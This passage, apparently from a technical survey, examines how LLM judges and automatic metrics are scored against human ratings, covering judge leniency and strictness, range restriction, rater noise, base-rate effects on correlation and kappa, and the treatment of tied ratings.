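Several studies from 2025 found that judges score generously. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time and without a reference. One response in each pair was already labelled as better. The better responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, but two of the strongest judges also gave the worse ones averages between 7 and 8, and ties were common. The researchers' explanation is that most responses seem strong when a judge sees them alone. Because there were no human ratings of these responses on the same scale, the result is better evidence that scores bunch together than that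 judges are lenient.

In *GUIDE* (2025), human reviewers' ratings of research papers averaged 5.13, with a variance of 1.46. GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 6.40, with a variance of 0.10, and the other language models also gave higher ratings in a much narrower range than the reviewers did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal exam higher than the examining committee did in every case, and hardly distinguished strong answers from weak ones. That result comes from a handful of exam papers and one model, which is now old.

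Newer judges can be stricter than people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer, on dialogue replies, assistant answers and learners' essays. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, all four scored the outputs lower on average than people did. Running the LLM judges at higher effort or replacing them with more expensive models didn't change this. The gap was largest on the essays, where people put 36% of the ratings in the top two of five levels and none of these judges put more than 4.2% there.

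Rounding explains part of the gap on the essays. Nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which raised the human scores by about a quarter of a level on average. The rest of the gap may exist because raters followed conventions that the judges' rubric left out, because the judges applied the rubric too literally, or because they tend to avoid the top levels. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't distinguish among these causes. Decider, a second classifier, agreed with the raters on the essays about as well as they agreed with one another, so the underscoring isn't inevitable.

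A model can score good outputs too low and bad outputs too high whether it is lenient or harsh overall. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 student essays from 1 to 6. The essays were written by people and mostly weak or middling, with an average score of 2.9, so good ones were rare. Essays that people gave a 6 got 4.00 on average from the models, and essays that people gave a 1 got 2.15. The median model matched the human score on only 3% of the essays that people gave a 5 or 6. Every model compressed the scale in this way, but 12 were stricter than people overall and the other six weren't.

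Part of this compression comes from noise in the human ratings. Some essays rated 6 got that score partly by luck, so a second person would give the group less than 6 on average. Human agreement on the dataset is 0.745 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalises large differences more. For two equally strict raters, kappa behaves much like a correlation, so a second rater would average about 5.2 on those essays. The models' 4.00 is far below that.

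Using more of the scale would close only part of the gap. If a scorer's relation to human ratings is roughly linear, each extra point of human rating raises its average score by the correlation times the ratio of its spread to the human spread. The median model here had a correlation of 0.53 (Spearman) and 0.62 times the human spread, which gives 0.33, close to the 0.37 implied by the averages of 4.00 and 2.15. Stretching the model's scores to match the human spread would raise this figure only to 0.53.

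Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to find the model output at which each human score level begins. Applying these cutoffs to the best single model raised the share of top essays that got a top score from 9% to 53%, but agreement with people fell from 0.575 to 0.538 because many weaker essays also got extreme scores. Agreement reached 0.758 only when they averaged three models and added essay length, which alone predicts human scores better (0.688) than any of the models. They conclude that poor calibration, rather than a lack of capacity, limits the models, but most of the gain came from essay length. Stronger models may need less correction. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 uncorrected on a subset of 50 essays, though with so few essays the true figure could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

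Yes-or-no judges have the same trouble in a simpler form, and here one judge can be lenient and harsh at once. Let $\theta$ be the share of a system's outputs that are really correct, $q_1$ the chance that the judge accepts a correct output and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The judge accepts on average a share of

$$\theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If 40% of a system's outputs are correct, the judge reports 54%, and if 95% are correct, it reports 87%. The two errors cancel at 75%, so the reported score is too high for systems below that level and too low for systems above it.

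The share of valid outputs at which a judge goes from overstating a system's quality to understating it varies by judge. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback for 366 incorrect student programs. The judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. At those rates, a judge overstates a system's quality until about 95% of the system's outputs are valid.

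The prompt also affects how high a judge's scores are. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of acceptances among the examples in the prompt of a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. When a quarter or half of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. When most were acceptances, the rate rose to 86% on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the consensus. Using mostly rejections did not cause a comparable drop. A developer who fills a prompt with examples of good outputs may therefore get a lenient judge without noticing.

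A judge model's internal states may contain some of the information that its score lacks. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, trained small classifiers on the internal states of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 while the models scored news summaries. The classifiers usually agreed with expert ratings better than the models' own scores did. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they had learned from expert ratings and the judges hadn't. Girrbach and colleagues got finer-grained scores without training by averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

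### Too low and still in the right order

Correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that marks down every good output can correlate better with human ratings than a judge whose scores are closer to them.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Average error | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | | |
| Judge A | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
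| Judge B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.78 |

Judge A gives each reply half its human rating plus half a point. All five scores are too low, and the error is larger for better replies, rising from 1 point on the weakest to 2.5 on the best. But the scores lie on a straight line against the human ratings, so all three correlation coefficients equal 1. Judge B's scores are three times closer to the human ratings, but it looks worse by correlation because its small errors go in different directions.

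Language-model judges can shift their scores in this way without changing the rankings much. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), language models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models put most solutions near 10. When the researchers reran the GPT-OSS judges with different prompts, the scores moved up or down, but the rankings from different prompts had Spearman correlations above 0.9. Rewording the prompt can therefore change how strict these judges are, and this would barely affect their correlation with human ratings.

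*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that LLM judges of essays differ greatly in strictness, which the usual agreement statistics don't report. It recommends measuring a judge's strictness separately and repeating the measurement, because providers can change or withdraw a model without notice.

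## How does a skewed mix of ratings change the correlation of an unchanged metric?

A metric's correlation with human ratings can fall even when the metric gets no worse. For example, a metric might always score outputs exactly one point away from the human rating, above it as often as below, with the same errors on bad outputs as on good ones. The table shows this metric's scores for two outputs at each rating.

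| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric score, first output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metric score, second output | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Pearson's r is 0.86 over all 12 outputs, 0.63 over the six that people rated 4 or higher, and 0.45 over the four that they rated 5 or 6. The metric's errors are one point throughout. A one-point error is small when the ratings run from 1 to 6, but it is as large as the whole difference between a 5 and a 6.

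### Range restriction

Statisticians call this loss of correlation "range restriction". To calculate its size, we can scale the human ratings and the metric scores so that each has a standard deviation of 1 over the full range of outputs. If their correlation over that range is $r$, the best straight line for predicting the score from the rating has slope $r$, and the scores scatter around it with variance $1-r^2$.

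Now keep only some of the outputs, chosen by rating, so that the standard deviation of the ratings shrinks to $u$. If the relation is linear and the scatter is equally wide at every rating, the line and the scatter stay as they were. The variance of the scores is now $r^2u^2$ from the line plus $1-r^2$ from the scatter, and the covariance of scores and ratings is $ru^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

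$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $u = 0.5$, the formula gives $0.30/\sqrt{0.73} = 0.35$. For the metric in the table above, the standard deviation of the ratings falls from 1.71 to 0.50, so $u = 0.29$. The formula then lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45, which matches the direct calculation.

| Correlation over the full range | $u = 0.75$ | $u = 0.5$ | $u = 0.25$ |
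|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Halving the spread of the ratings lowers a strong metric's correlation by a fifth and a weak one's by nearly half. The order of the three metrics stays the same in every column. Two metrics can therefore still be compared fairly on the same skewed outputs if both have a linear relation to the ratings and even scatter. When the range is very narrow, the gaps between metrics shrink, so chance can more easily reverse the order.

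The formula comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Karl Pearson published corrections for range restriction in 1903. Robert Thorndike, who edited *Research Problems and Techniques*, an account of how the US Army Air Forces selected aircrew, published the best-known versions in 1949. Testers need them because a university sees the later grades only of the applicants it admits. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give Thorndike's correction for selection on the test score itself, which is the formula above run backwards:

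$$r = \frac{r'/u}{\sqrt{1+r'^2\,(1/u^2-1)}}$$

The correction turns a correlation of 0.35 back into 0.60 when $u = 0.5$. According to Pfaffel and colleagues, it assumes the same linear relation and even scatter, but corrected correlations are usually closer to the true value than uncorrected ones even when the data violate these assumptions.

*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test for the effect of indirect range restriction* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among the people it admitted. Judging a metric by its correlation on mostly good outputs is the same mistake if the metric is meant to separate good outputs from bad. But a developer choosing between two strong systems has few bad outputs to sort and mainly needs to rank good ones, so the low correlation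 is then a fair measure of how little the metric helps.

Thorndike's correction is also harder to apply to generated text than to examinations because it requires the standard deviation over the full range. For an examination, the full range means all applicants, but generated outputs have no natural population, since a researcher can add as many bad ones as they like. Even in personnel selection, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had systematically overcorrected for range restriction.

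Range restriction shows up clearly in real metric scores. In *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, Fomicheva and Specia (2019) sorted 3,360 translations into English by human score, each averaged over up to 15 people, and split them into four equal groups. The table shows the results for Meteor, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and paraphrases. The second row applies the formula to Meteor's overall correlation, assuming that the human scores follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.19 times the full value in each middle quarter and 0.49 times in each outer quarter.

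| Pearson's r | Worst quarter | Second | Third | Best quarter | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Expected from range restriction alone | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.32 | |

Range restriction alone accounts for the drop in the two middle quarters, but not for the difference between the best and worst quarters. Some of the best translations match the reference word for word, which makes them easy to score, and without them the correlation in the best quarter falls to 0.35. In the worst quarter, Meteor's correlation is lower than the formula predicts, which suggests that its scatter is uneven. Fomicheva and Specia warn that uneven scatter can seriously bias this kind of comparison between groups. All 20 metrics in this test had a lower correlation in every quarter than over the whole set.

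### Rater noise

Suppose a rating is the output's real quality plus random noise. Rater reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from quality:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{quality variance}}{\text{quality variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

If the quality variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.5, reliability is $1/1.5 = 0.67$. If a test set contains mostly good outputs and the quality variance falls to 0.25, reliability falls to $0.25/0.75 = 0.33$ with the same raters and the same noise, because the outputs differ less in quality.

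Rating noise that is unrelated to the metric's errors widens the spread of the ratings but doesn't change their covariance with the metric's scores. The metric's correlation with the ratings therefore equals its correlation with real quality times the square root of the ratings' reliability. Psychologists call this reduction attenuation. The table combines attenuation with range restriction for a metric whose correlation with real quality is 0.6 over the full range.

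| | Full range | Mostly good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality variance | 1 | 0.25 |
| Noise variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reliability | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Metric's correlation with real quality | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Metric's correlation with the ratings | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| A perfect metric's correlation with the ratings | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| A second, equally noisy rater's correlation with the ratings | 0.67 | 0.33 |

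The observed correlation falls from 0.49 to 0.20, although neither the metric nor the raters have changed. Even a metric that measured quality exactly would reach only 0.58 on the skewed set. That metric would still correlate better with the ratings than a second rater would, so agreement between raters isn't an upper limit on what a metric can achieve.

Collecting more ratings reduces only the rater noise. Averaging three raters per output cuts the noise variance to a third and gives observed correlations of 0.56 on the balanced set and 0.27 on the skewed set. With unlimited raters, the correlations would be 0.60 and 0.35, and the remaining gap comes from range restriction. Bringing reliability on the skewed set back up to 0.67 would take four raters per output instead of one.

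Rater noise may not stay constant, however. Fomicheva and Specia found that people have more trouble evaluating low-quality translations than high-quality ones. Where that holds, a set of mostly good outputs also has less noise, and the observed correlation falls by less than in the table.

These formulas give a rough idea of how much skew contributed to the weak correlations in the 2017 restaurant and hotel study. On the RNNLG system's hotel sentences, no word-based metric had a correlation above 0.09 with the informativeness ratings, which had a standard deviation of 0.81. A set with equal numbers of every rating from 1 to 6 would have a standard deviation of 1.71. Thorndike's correction for that wider spread raises the correlation from 0.09 to 0.19.

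Allowing for rater noise raises the estimate further. The raters' agreement on the hotel data was 0.50. If that is also the reliability of the final ratings, half of their variance of 0.66 is noise. A balanced set would have the same noise variance, 0.33, but a quality variance of 2.59 instead of 0.33. The metric's correlation with real quality would be $0.09/\sqrt{0.5} = 0.13$ on the actual sentences and, after correcting for range, 0.34 on the balanced set. Its correlation with the balanced set's ratings would be slightly lower, 0.32, because those ratings still contain some noise.

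So a balanced test might have produced a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 instead of 0.09, which is much higher but still weak. This estimate is uncertain because random scores did equally well in that study, and correcting such a small correlation magnifies its sampling error. The study also used Spearman's rho, while the formulas apply to Pearson's r.

### The share of good outputs

Many tests sort outputs only into good and bad. The base rate $p$ is here the share of good outputs, and $q = 1-p$ is the share of bad ones. Suppose the metric's scores for good and bad outputs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and good outputs score $d = 1.5$ higher on average.

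The correlation between a numerical score and a yes-or-no label is the gap between the two group averages, multiplied by $\sqrt{pq}$ and divided by the standard deviation of all the scores together. Pfaffel and colleagues use this formula, the point-biserial correlation, to explain why the base rate matters so much. The variance of all the scores is 1 from within the groups plus $d^2pq$ from the gap between them, so

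$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{1+d^2pq}}$$

A second measure of the same metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), does not use the base rate. The ROC curve plots the share of good outputs that score above a threshold against the share of bad outputs that do, for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. It is 0.5 for random scores, 1 for a perfect metric, and 0.86 when the scores of good and bad outputs form two bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart.

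| Share of good outputs | Pearson's r | Kendall's tau-b | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 79% | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The AUC stays the same because each of the two shares is a percentage within its own class, so the size of the other class doesn't matter. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make this argument for LLM judges. Switching from Pearson's r to a rank correlation doesn't help, since tau-b falls just as steeply. A skewed set has more ties, which are pairs of outputs with the same label.

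The base-rate effect is a form of range restriction. A yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{pq}$, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.22 when 95% of the outputs are good. The ratio of the two, $u$, is 0.44, so the range-restriction formula lowers a correlation of 0.60 to 0.31, as in the table. A test set with 95% bad outputs would lower the correlation by the same amount.

In the 2017 study, people rated 79% of the outputs good for informativeness. If the ratings only separated good outputs from the rest, this mix would lower a correlation of 0.60 to 0.52. If they only separated the lowest-rated 7% from the rest, the same correlation would fall to 0.36, which is still above 0.1.

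Skew still affects how precisely a test measures the AUC. The median set in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed had 170 outputs. If 95% of those are good, only eight or nine are bad, and the standard error of an AUC of 0.86 is about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for a balanced set of the same size. The skewed test gives the right AUC on average, but any single result could be well off.

### Agreement beyond chance

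When people and an LLM judge both assign labels, researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of a correlation. Let $P_o$ be the share of outputs on which the two agree. Let $P_e$ be the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates but assigned them at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

If a judge is right on 80% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones, it labels half the outputs in a balanced set good, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is $0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. If only 5% of the outputs are bad, the judge labels $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 77\%$ of them good. Chance agreement is then $0.95 \times 0.77 + 0.05 \times 0.23 = 0.743$, and kappa is $0.057/0.257 = 0.22$. The judge is still right 80% of the time, but its agreement drops from "moderate" to "fair" on the widely used scale that *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and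 colleagues, 2025) applies to LLM judges.

Medical statisticians have argued about this for decades. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) discussed how strongly kappa depends on prevalence, the medical term for the base rate. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) described two paradoxes, the first being that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53, or 88%, but 52 of those were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers split the 53 agreed cases into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

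The second paradox is that raters who differ in how often they use a label can have a higher kappa than raters who don't, even when both pairs agree equally often. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 outputs. If each calls 80 of them good, chance agreement is 0.68 and kappa is 0.06. If one calls 80 good and the other only 50, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40.

Critics of kappa mostly object to how it defines chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that kappa's chance-agreement term, $P_e$, describes raters who always guess. If two experts label most cases positive because most cases really are positive, the formula still treats much of their agreement as luck. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed AC1 as a more stable replacement.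 For two labels, AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of outputs that the two raters call good. In one of the 2×2 tables in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative despite high agreement, while AC1 is close to the observed agreement.

Werner Vach defended kappa in a 2005 reply titled *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. He argued that this dependence follows directly from kappa's purpose, which is to compare the observed agreement with what chance would produce on the same data. On the set with 5% bad outputs, a judge that calls everything good agrees with people 95% of the time but finds none of the bad outputs. Its kappa is 0, which seems right, while its AC1 is 0.95.

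AC1 also depends on the mix. For the judge that is right 80% of the time, it rises from 0.60 on the balanced set to 0.74 on the skewed one, while kappa falls. The fall in kappa reflects a real drop in the reliability of the judge's rejections. On the balanced set, 80% of the outputs it rejects are bad. On the skewed set only 17% are, so anyone who relied on its rejections there would discard mostly good outputs. Kappa describes a judge and a dataset together, not the judge alone.

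The same problem occurs with LLM judges. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label chatbot replies as socially biased or not, and three of the researchers labelled 125 of the replies. The judge agreed with the majority of the three on 79% of the replies, but kappa was 0.31. Rearranging the kappa formula gives a chance agreement of $(0.79-0.31)/(1-0.31) = 0.70$, so roughly 82% of the labels fell into one class. Kappa among the three researchers was only 0.35, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

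Because the labels were imbalanced, Hida and colleagues reported AC1 (0.70) in the main text and kappa in an appendix. AC1 makes the judge look better than the evidence justifies. If people labelled about 18% of the replies biased, a judge that labelled every reply unbiased would agree with them 82% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.78, which is higher than the real judge's 0.70.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 in the ten it compared. The study with the lowest kappa reported 80% agreement on the same data, and the review uses this gap to show that kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when one rating category dominates. However, these two figures imply a chance agreement of $(0.80-0.59)/(1-0.59) = 0.51$. If the labels were yes-or-no, that is almost exactly what an even split would give, so the example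 would show no skew. A chance agreement of 0.51 would point to a dominant category only if the raters used more labels, since five equally common labels, for example, give 0.20.

A change in the mix can also reverse the ranking of two judges. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 break a safety rule. The last two rows below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
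|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 76% | 57% |
| Harmless outputs passed | 85% | 92% |
| Overall agreement with the correct labels | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa with 8.3% violations | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Kappa with 50% violations | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B has the higher kappa on the skewed set because false alarms lower kappa more when violations are rare. Judge A has the higher kappa on a balanced set because it catches more violations. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A and recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the first two rows, which doesn't depend on the mix. They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the correct labels are known. Their preference fits their aim of measuring how often different models break the rules. A moderator who has to review every flagged output might reasonably prefer Judge B, which raises 69 false alarms to Judge A's 133.

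### Comparing correlations across datasets

Correlations from datasets with different mixes of ratings can't be compared directly. Suppose one paper reports a correlation of 0.45 for its metric on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, and another reports 0.35 for a different metric on a set with 95% good outputs. The second metric separates good from bad outputs better, despite its lower correlation. Solving the base-rate formula for $d$ gives a separation of 1.7 standard deviations (an AUC of 0.89) for the second metric and 1.0 (an AUC of 0.76) for the first.

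The same problem affects claims that a metric gets worse as systems improve. If researchers test a metric on outputs from 2020 and then on much better outputs from 2026, its correlation will probably fall even if it is as accurate as before. To establish that it has become less accurate, they would have to show either that its errors have grown or that the correlation fell by more than the narrower range, lower reliability and new base rate would produce.

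When most outputs are good, a low correlation can come from either a good metric or a bad one. On a set with 95% good outputs, a correlation of 0.31 corresponds to an AUC of 0.86, while a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to an AUC of 0.63, which is not much better than guessing.

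## How does the rating scale limit the result?

People usually rate outputs on a scale with only a few points, while most metrics give scores with many decimal places. When most outputs are good, a large share of them get the same rating. Giving these outputs slightly different scores lowers a metric's correlation with the ratings, even if the metric never scores a worse output above a better one. This would happen even if the ratings contained no noise.

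### The highest correlation a metric can reach

Suppose a metric never gives two outputs the same score and always scores a higher-rated output above a lower-rated one. No metric without ties could agree better with these ratings. Let $p_k$ be the share of outputs rated $k$.

If $T_h$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the human ratings and $T_m$ the number that tie only in the metric's scores, tau-b is

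$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

This metric has no discordant pairs and no ties, so $D$ and $T_m$ are zero. In a large set, two outputs picked at random have the same rating with probability $\sum p_k^2$. The concordant pairs are therefore a share $1-\sum p_k^2$ of all pairs, the human ties are the rest, and

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1-\sum p_k^2}{\sqrt{1-\sum p_k^2}} = \sqrt{1-\sum p_k^2}$$

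For Spearman's rho, outputs with the same rating share the average of the ranks they occupy. The metric's ranks run from 1 to $n$ and have a variance of about $n^2/12$. The $np_k$ outputs at level $k$ occupy consecutive ranks, whose variance around their own average is about $n^2p_k^2/12$. Sharing the average rank removes that variance. Over all levels the loss is $\sum p_k \cdot n^2p_k^2/12$, so the human ranks keep a share $1-\sum p_k^3$ of the metric's variance. Each shared rank is the average of the metric's ranks at that level, which makes the covariance of the two sets of ranks equal to the variance of the human ranks. The correlation is then the square root of the share that remains:

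$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1-\sum p_k^3}$$

| Distribution of ratings | Highest Spearman's rho | Highest tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 50% / 50% | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Two levels, 79% / 21% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Two levels, 95% / 5% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Six levels, equally used | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Six levels, with 50% sixes, 29% fives, 14% fours, 4% threes, 2% twos and 1% ones | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The second and last rows both have 79% good outputs, if good means a 5 or 6. The last row's limits are much higher because the scale still separates the 5s from the 6s. Merging ratings into "good" and "bad" before calculating a rank correlation can therefore lower the limits more than the skew itself does.

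Pearson's r has no fixed maximum of this kind, because a metric can give nearly identical scores to all outputs with the same human rating without any exact ties. But if the metric's scores follow a bell curve and people rate every output that scores above some cutoff as good, the highest possible r is 0.80 when half the outputs are good, 0.71 when 79% are good and 0.47 when 95% are good.

The limit also lowers the tau-b of imperfect metrics proportionally. If a metric never ties, its tau-b is the limit multiplied by the difference between the share of untied pairs it orders correctly and the share it orders incorrectly. A metric that orders 80% of these pairs correctly gets $0.6 \times 0.71 = 0.42$ on a 50/50 split and $0.6 \times 0.31 = 0.18$ on a 95/5 split. Dividing a reported tau-b by the limit removes the effect of the ties. For Spearman's rho, this correction is exact only when there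 are two rating levels.

Tied ratings explain very little of the weak correlations in the 2017 restaurant and hotel study. RNNLG's hotel sentences had an average informativeness rating of 5.47 and a standard deviation of 0.81. At most about 70% of them can have been rated 6, because with a larger share, the rest would need ratings low enough to push the standard deviation above 0.81 to keep the same average. Even with that many ties, a metric could have reached a Spearman's rho of at least 0.79, but the best word-based metric reached 0.09.

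### Rounding the metric's scores

One remedy is to put the metric on the raters' scale. Suppose people rate four sentences 6, 6, 6 and 5, and a metric scores them 1.00, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. Rho is 0.77 and tau-b is 0.71. If we convert the metric's 0–1 range to 1–6 and round, the scores become 6, 6, 6 and 4, and both coefficients rise to 1.

Novikova and colleagues tried rounding on SFREST, the San Francisco restaurant data, where their metrics had done worst at predicting which of two sentences people would rate higher or whether the two would tie. For informativeness, only one of the eleven word-based metrics beat random scores before rounding, and all eleven did afterwards. For naturalness, one did before rounding and none did afterwards. For quality, none did before or after.

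Some of the gain on informativeness may come from predicting more ties rather than from ordering sentences better. A random score that never ties gets half of the untied pairs right and all of the tied pairs wrong. In the study, random scores were right as little as 25% of the time, so for at least one combination of dataset and question, people must have given both sentences the same rating in about half of the pairs. Calling every pair a tie would have been right about half the time there, which matches the best result of any metric in the test.

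Rounding can also erase any order a metric had detected among good outputs. If the metric scores them all between 0.50 and 0.58, they all become 4s on a 1 to 6 scale.

### Giving credit for ties

A better remedy is to reward a metric for predicting ties correctly. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied translations that experts had scored by marking errors. Between 42% and 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had the same score, mostly because neither translation contained an error. The researchers give this example of why tau-b handles such data badly:

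| | Scores of six outputs | Tau-b | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| Metric A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Metric B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Metric A gets one pair out of 15 wrong. Metric B orders every untied pair correctly but misses all six ties, so its tau-b is $\sqrt{9/15}$, the maximum for a metric without ties. The two metrics have almost the same tau-b, but pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that a metric correctly orders or correctly ties, is 14/15 for A and 9/15 for B.

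Whether A is better depends on why the outputs tied. If experts found no errors in the first four outputs, B's scores show differences that don't exist. If the four outputs got the same rating because the scale had only a few steps, B may have detected real differences that the raters could not record. Deutsch and colleagues trust expert ties. Gao and colleagues agree for fine-grained error scores but warn that ties on a 1 to 5 scale may not be reliable.

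Pairwise accuracy alone would unfairly penalize metrics like COMET that almost never give two translations the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. They try the gaps between pairs of scores in the test data as thresholds and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. The table shows some of the results for 18 metrics on English-to-German translations from 2022, with each metric's rank in brackets. GEMBA-GPT-4 is GPT-4 prompted to score a translation directly.

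| Metric | Tau-b | Pairwise accuracy after tie calibration |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.270 (4) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | 0.573 (6) |
| Ties every pair | 0.000 (17) | 0.534 (18) |

MaTESe and GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked high on tau-b partly because researchers leave a sentence out of the average when a metric gives all its translations the same score, which makes tau-b zero divided by zero. MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, while MetricX's covered 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 sentences, MetricX had the higher correlation, 0.296 to 0.281. Deutsch and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this exclusion by sorting a metric's scores into a few wide buckets. Doing so with MetricX raised its average correlation by a large margin because many of the hardest sentences dropped out.

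Tie calibration also has a weakness when most outputs are good, because its threshold can be large enough to tie every pair. No metric can therefore score below the share of tied pairs, here 0.534. The best metric beats that by only seven points, and one metric with a negative tau-b gets the same 0.534 as the program that ties every pair. Accuracies from datasets with different shares of ties aren't comparable, and thresholds don't always transfer between datasets. For one English to German metric, a threshold chosen on 2021 data changed the 2022 accuracy by about 2%, but for Chinese to English, where the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%, the threshold did not transfer. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also reporting how well a metric predicts ties and how well it orders the untied pairs. COMET-22 was much better at predicting ties.

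Gao and colleagues checked which correlation coefficient best tells metrics apart. They tested every pair of their 32 metrics for a significant difference and averaged the p-values, so a lower average means the coefficient distinguishes metrics better. Pearson's r over pooled outputs had the lowest average, 0.107, and Kendall's tau at system level had the highest, 0.381. They also had GPT-4 Turbo rate each output up to ten times and averaged the ratings, which allows more possible scores and so fewer ties. Most correlations with human ratings rose as they averaged more ratings, but tau and all the system-level correlations barely changed. They count this against tau, because they expected a judge with finer scores to agree better with people.

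The evidence from Deutsch and colleagues favours pooled Pearson correlation for ranking metrics. It separates metrics sharply, but it is sensitive to extreme points, which can distort the result when bad outputs are rare. In one of their examples, adding a single extreme point to a noisy set raises Pearson's r to 0.99 and leaves Kendall's tau at 0.82. A few terrible outputs in a mostly good set can act as extreme points, and the correlation may then mostly reflect whether the metric gave them low scores.

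### Judges that keep giving the same score

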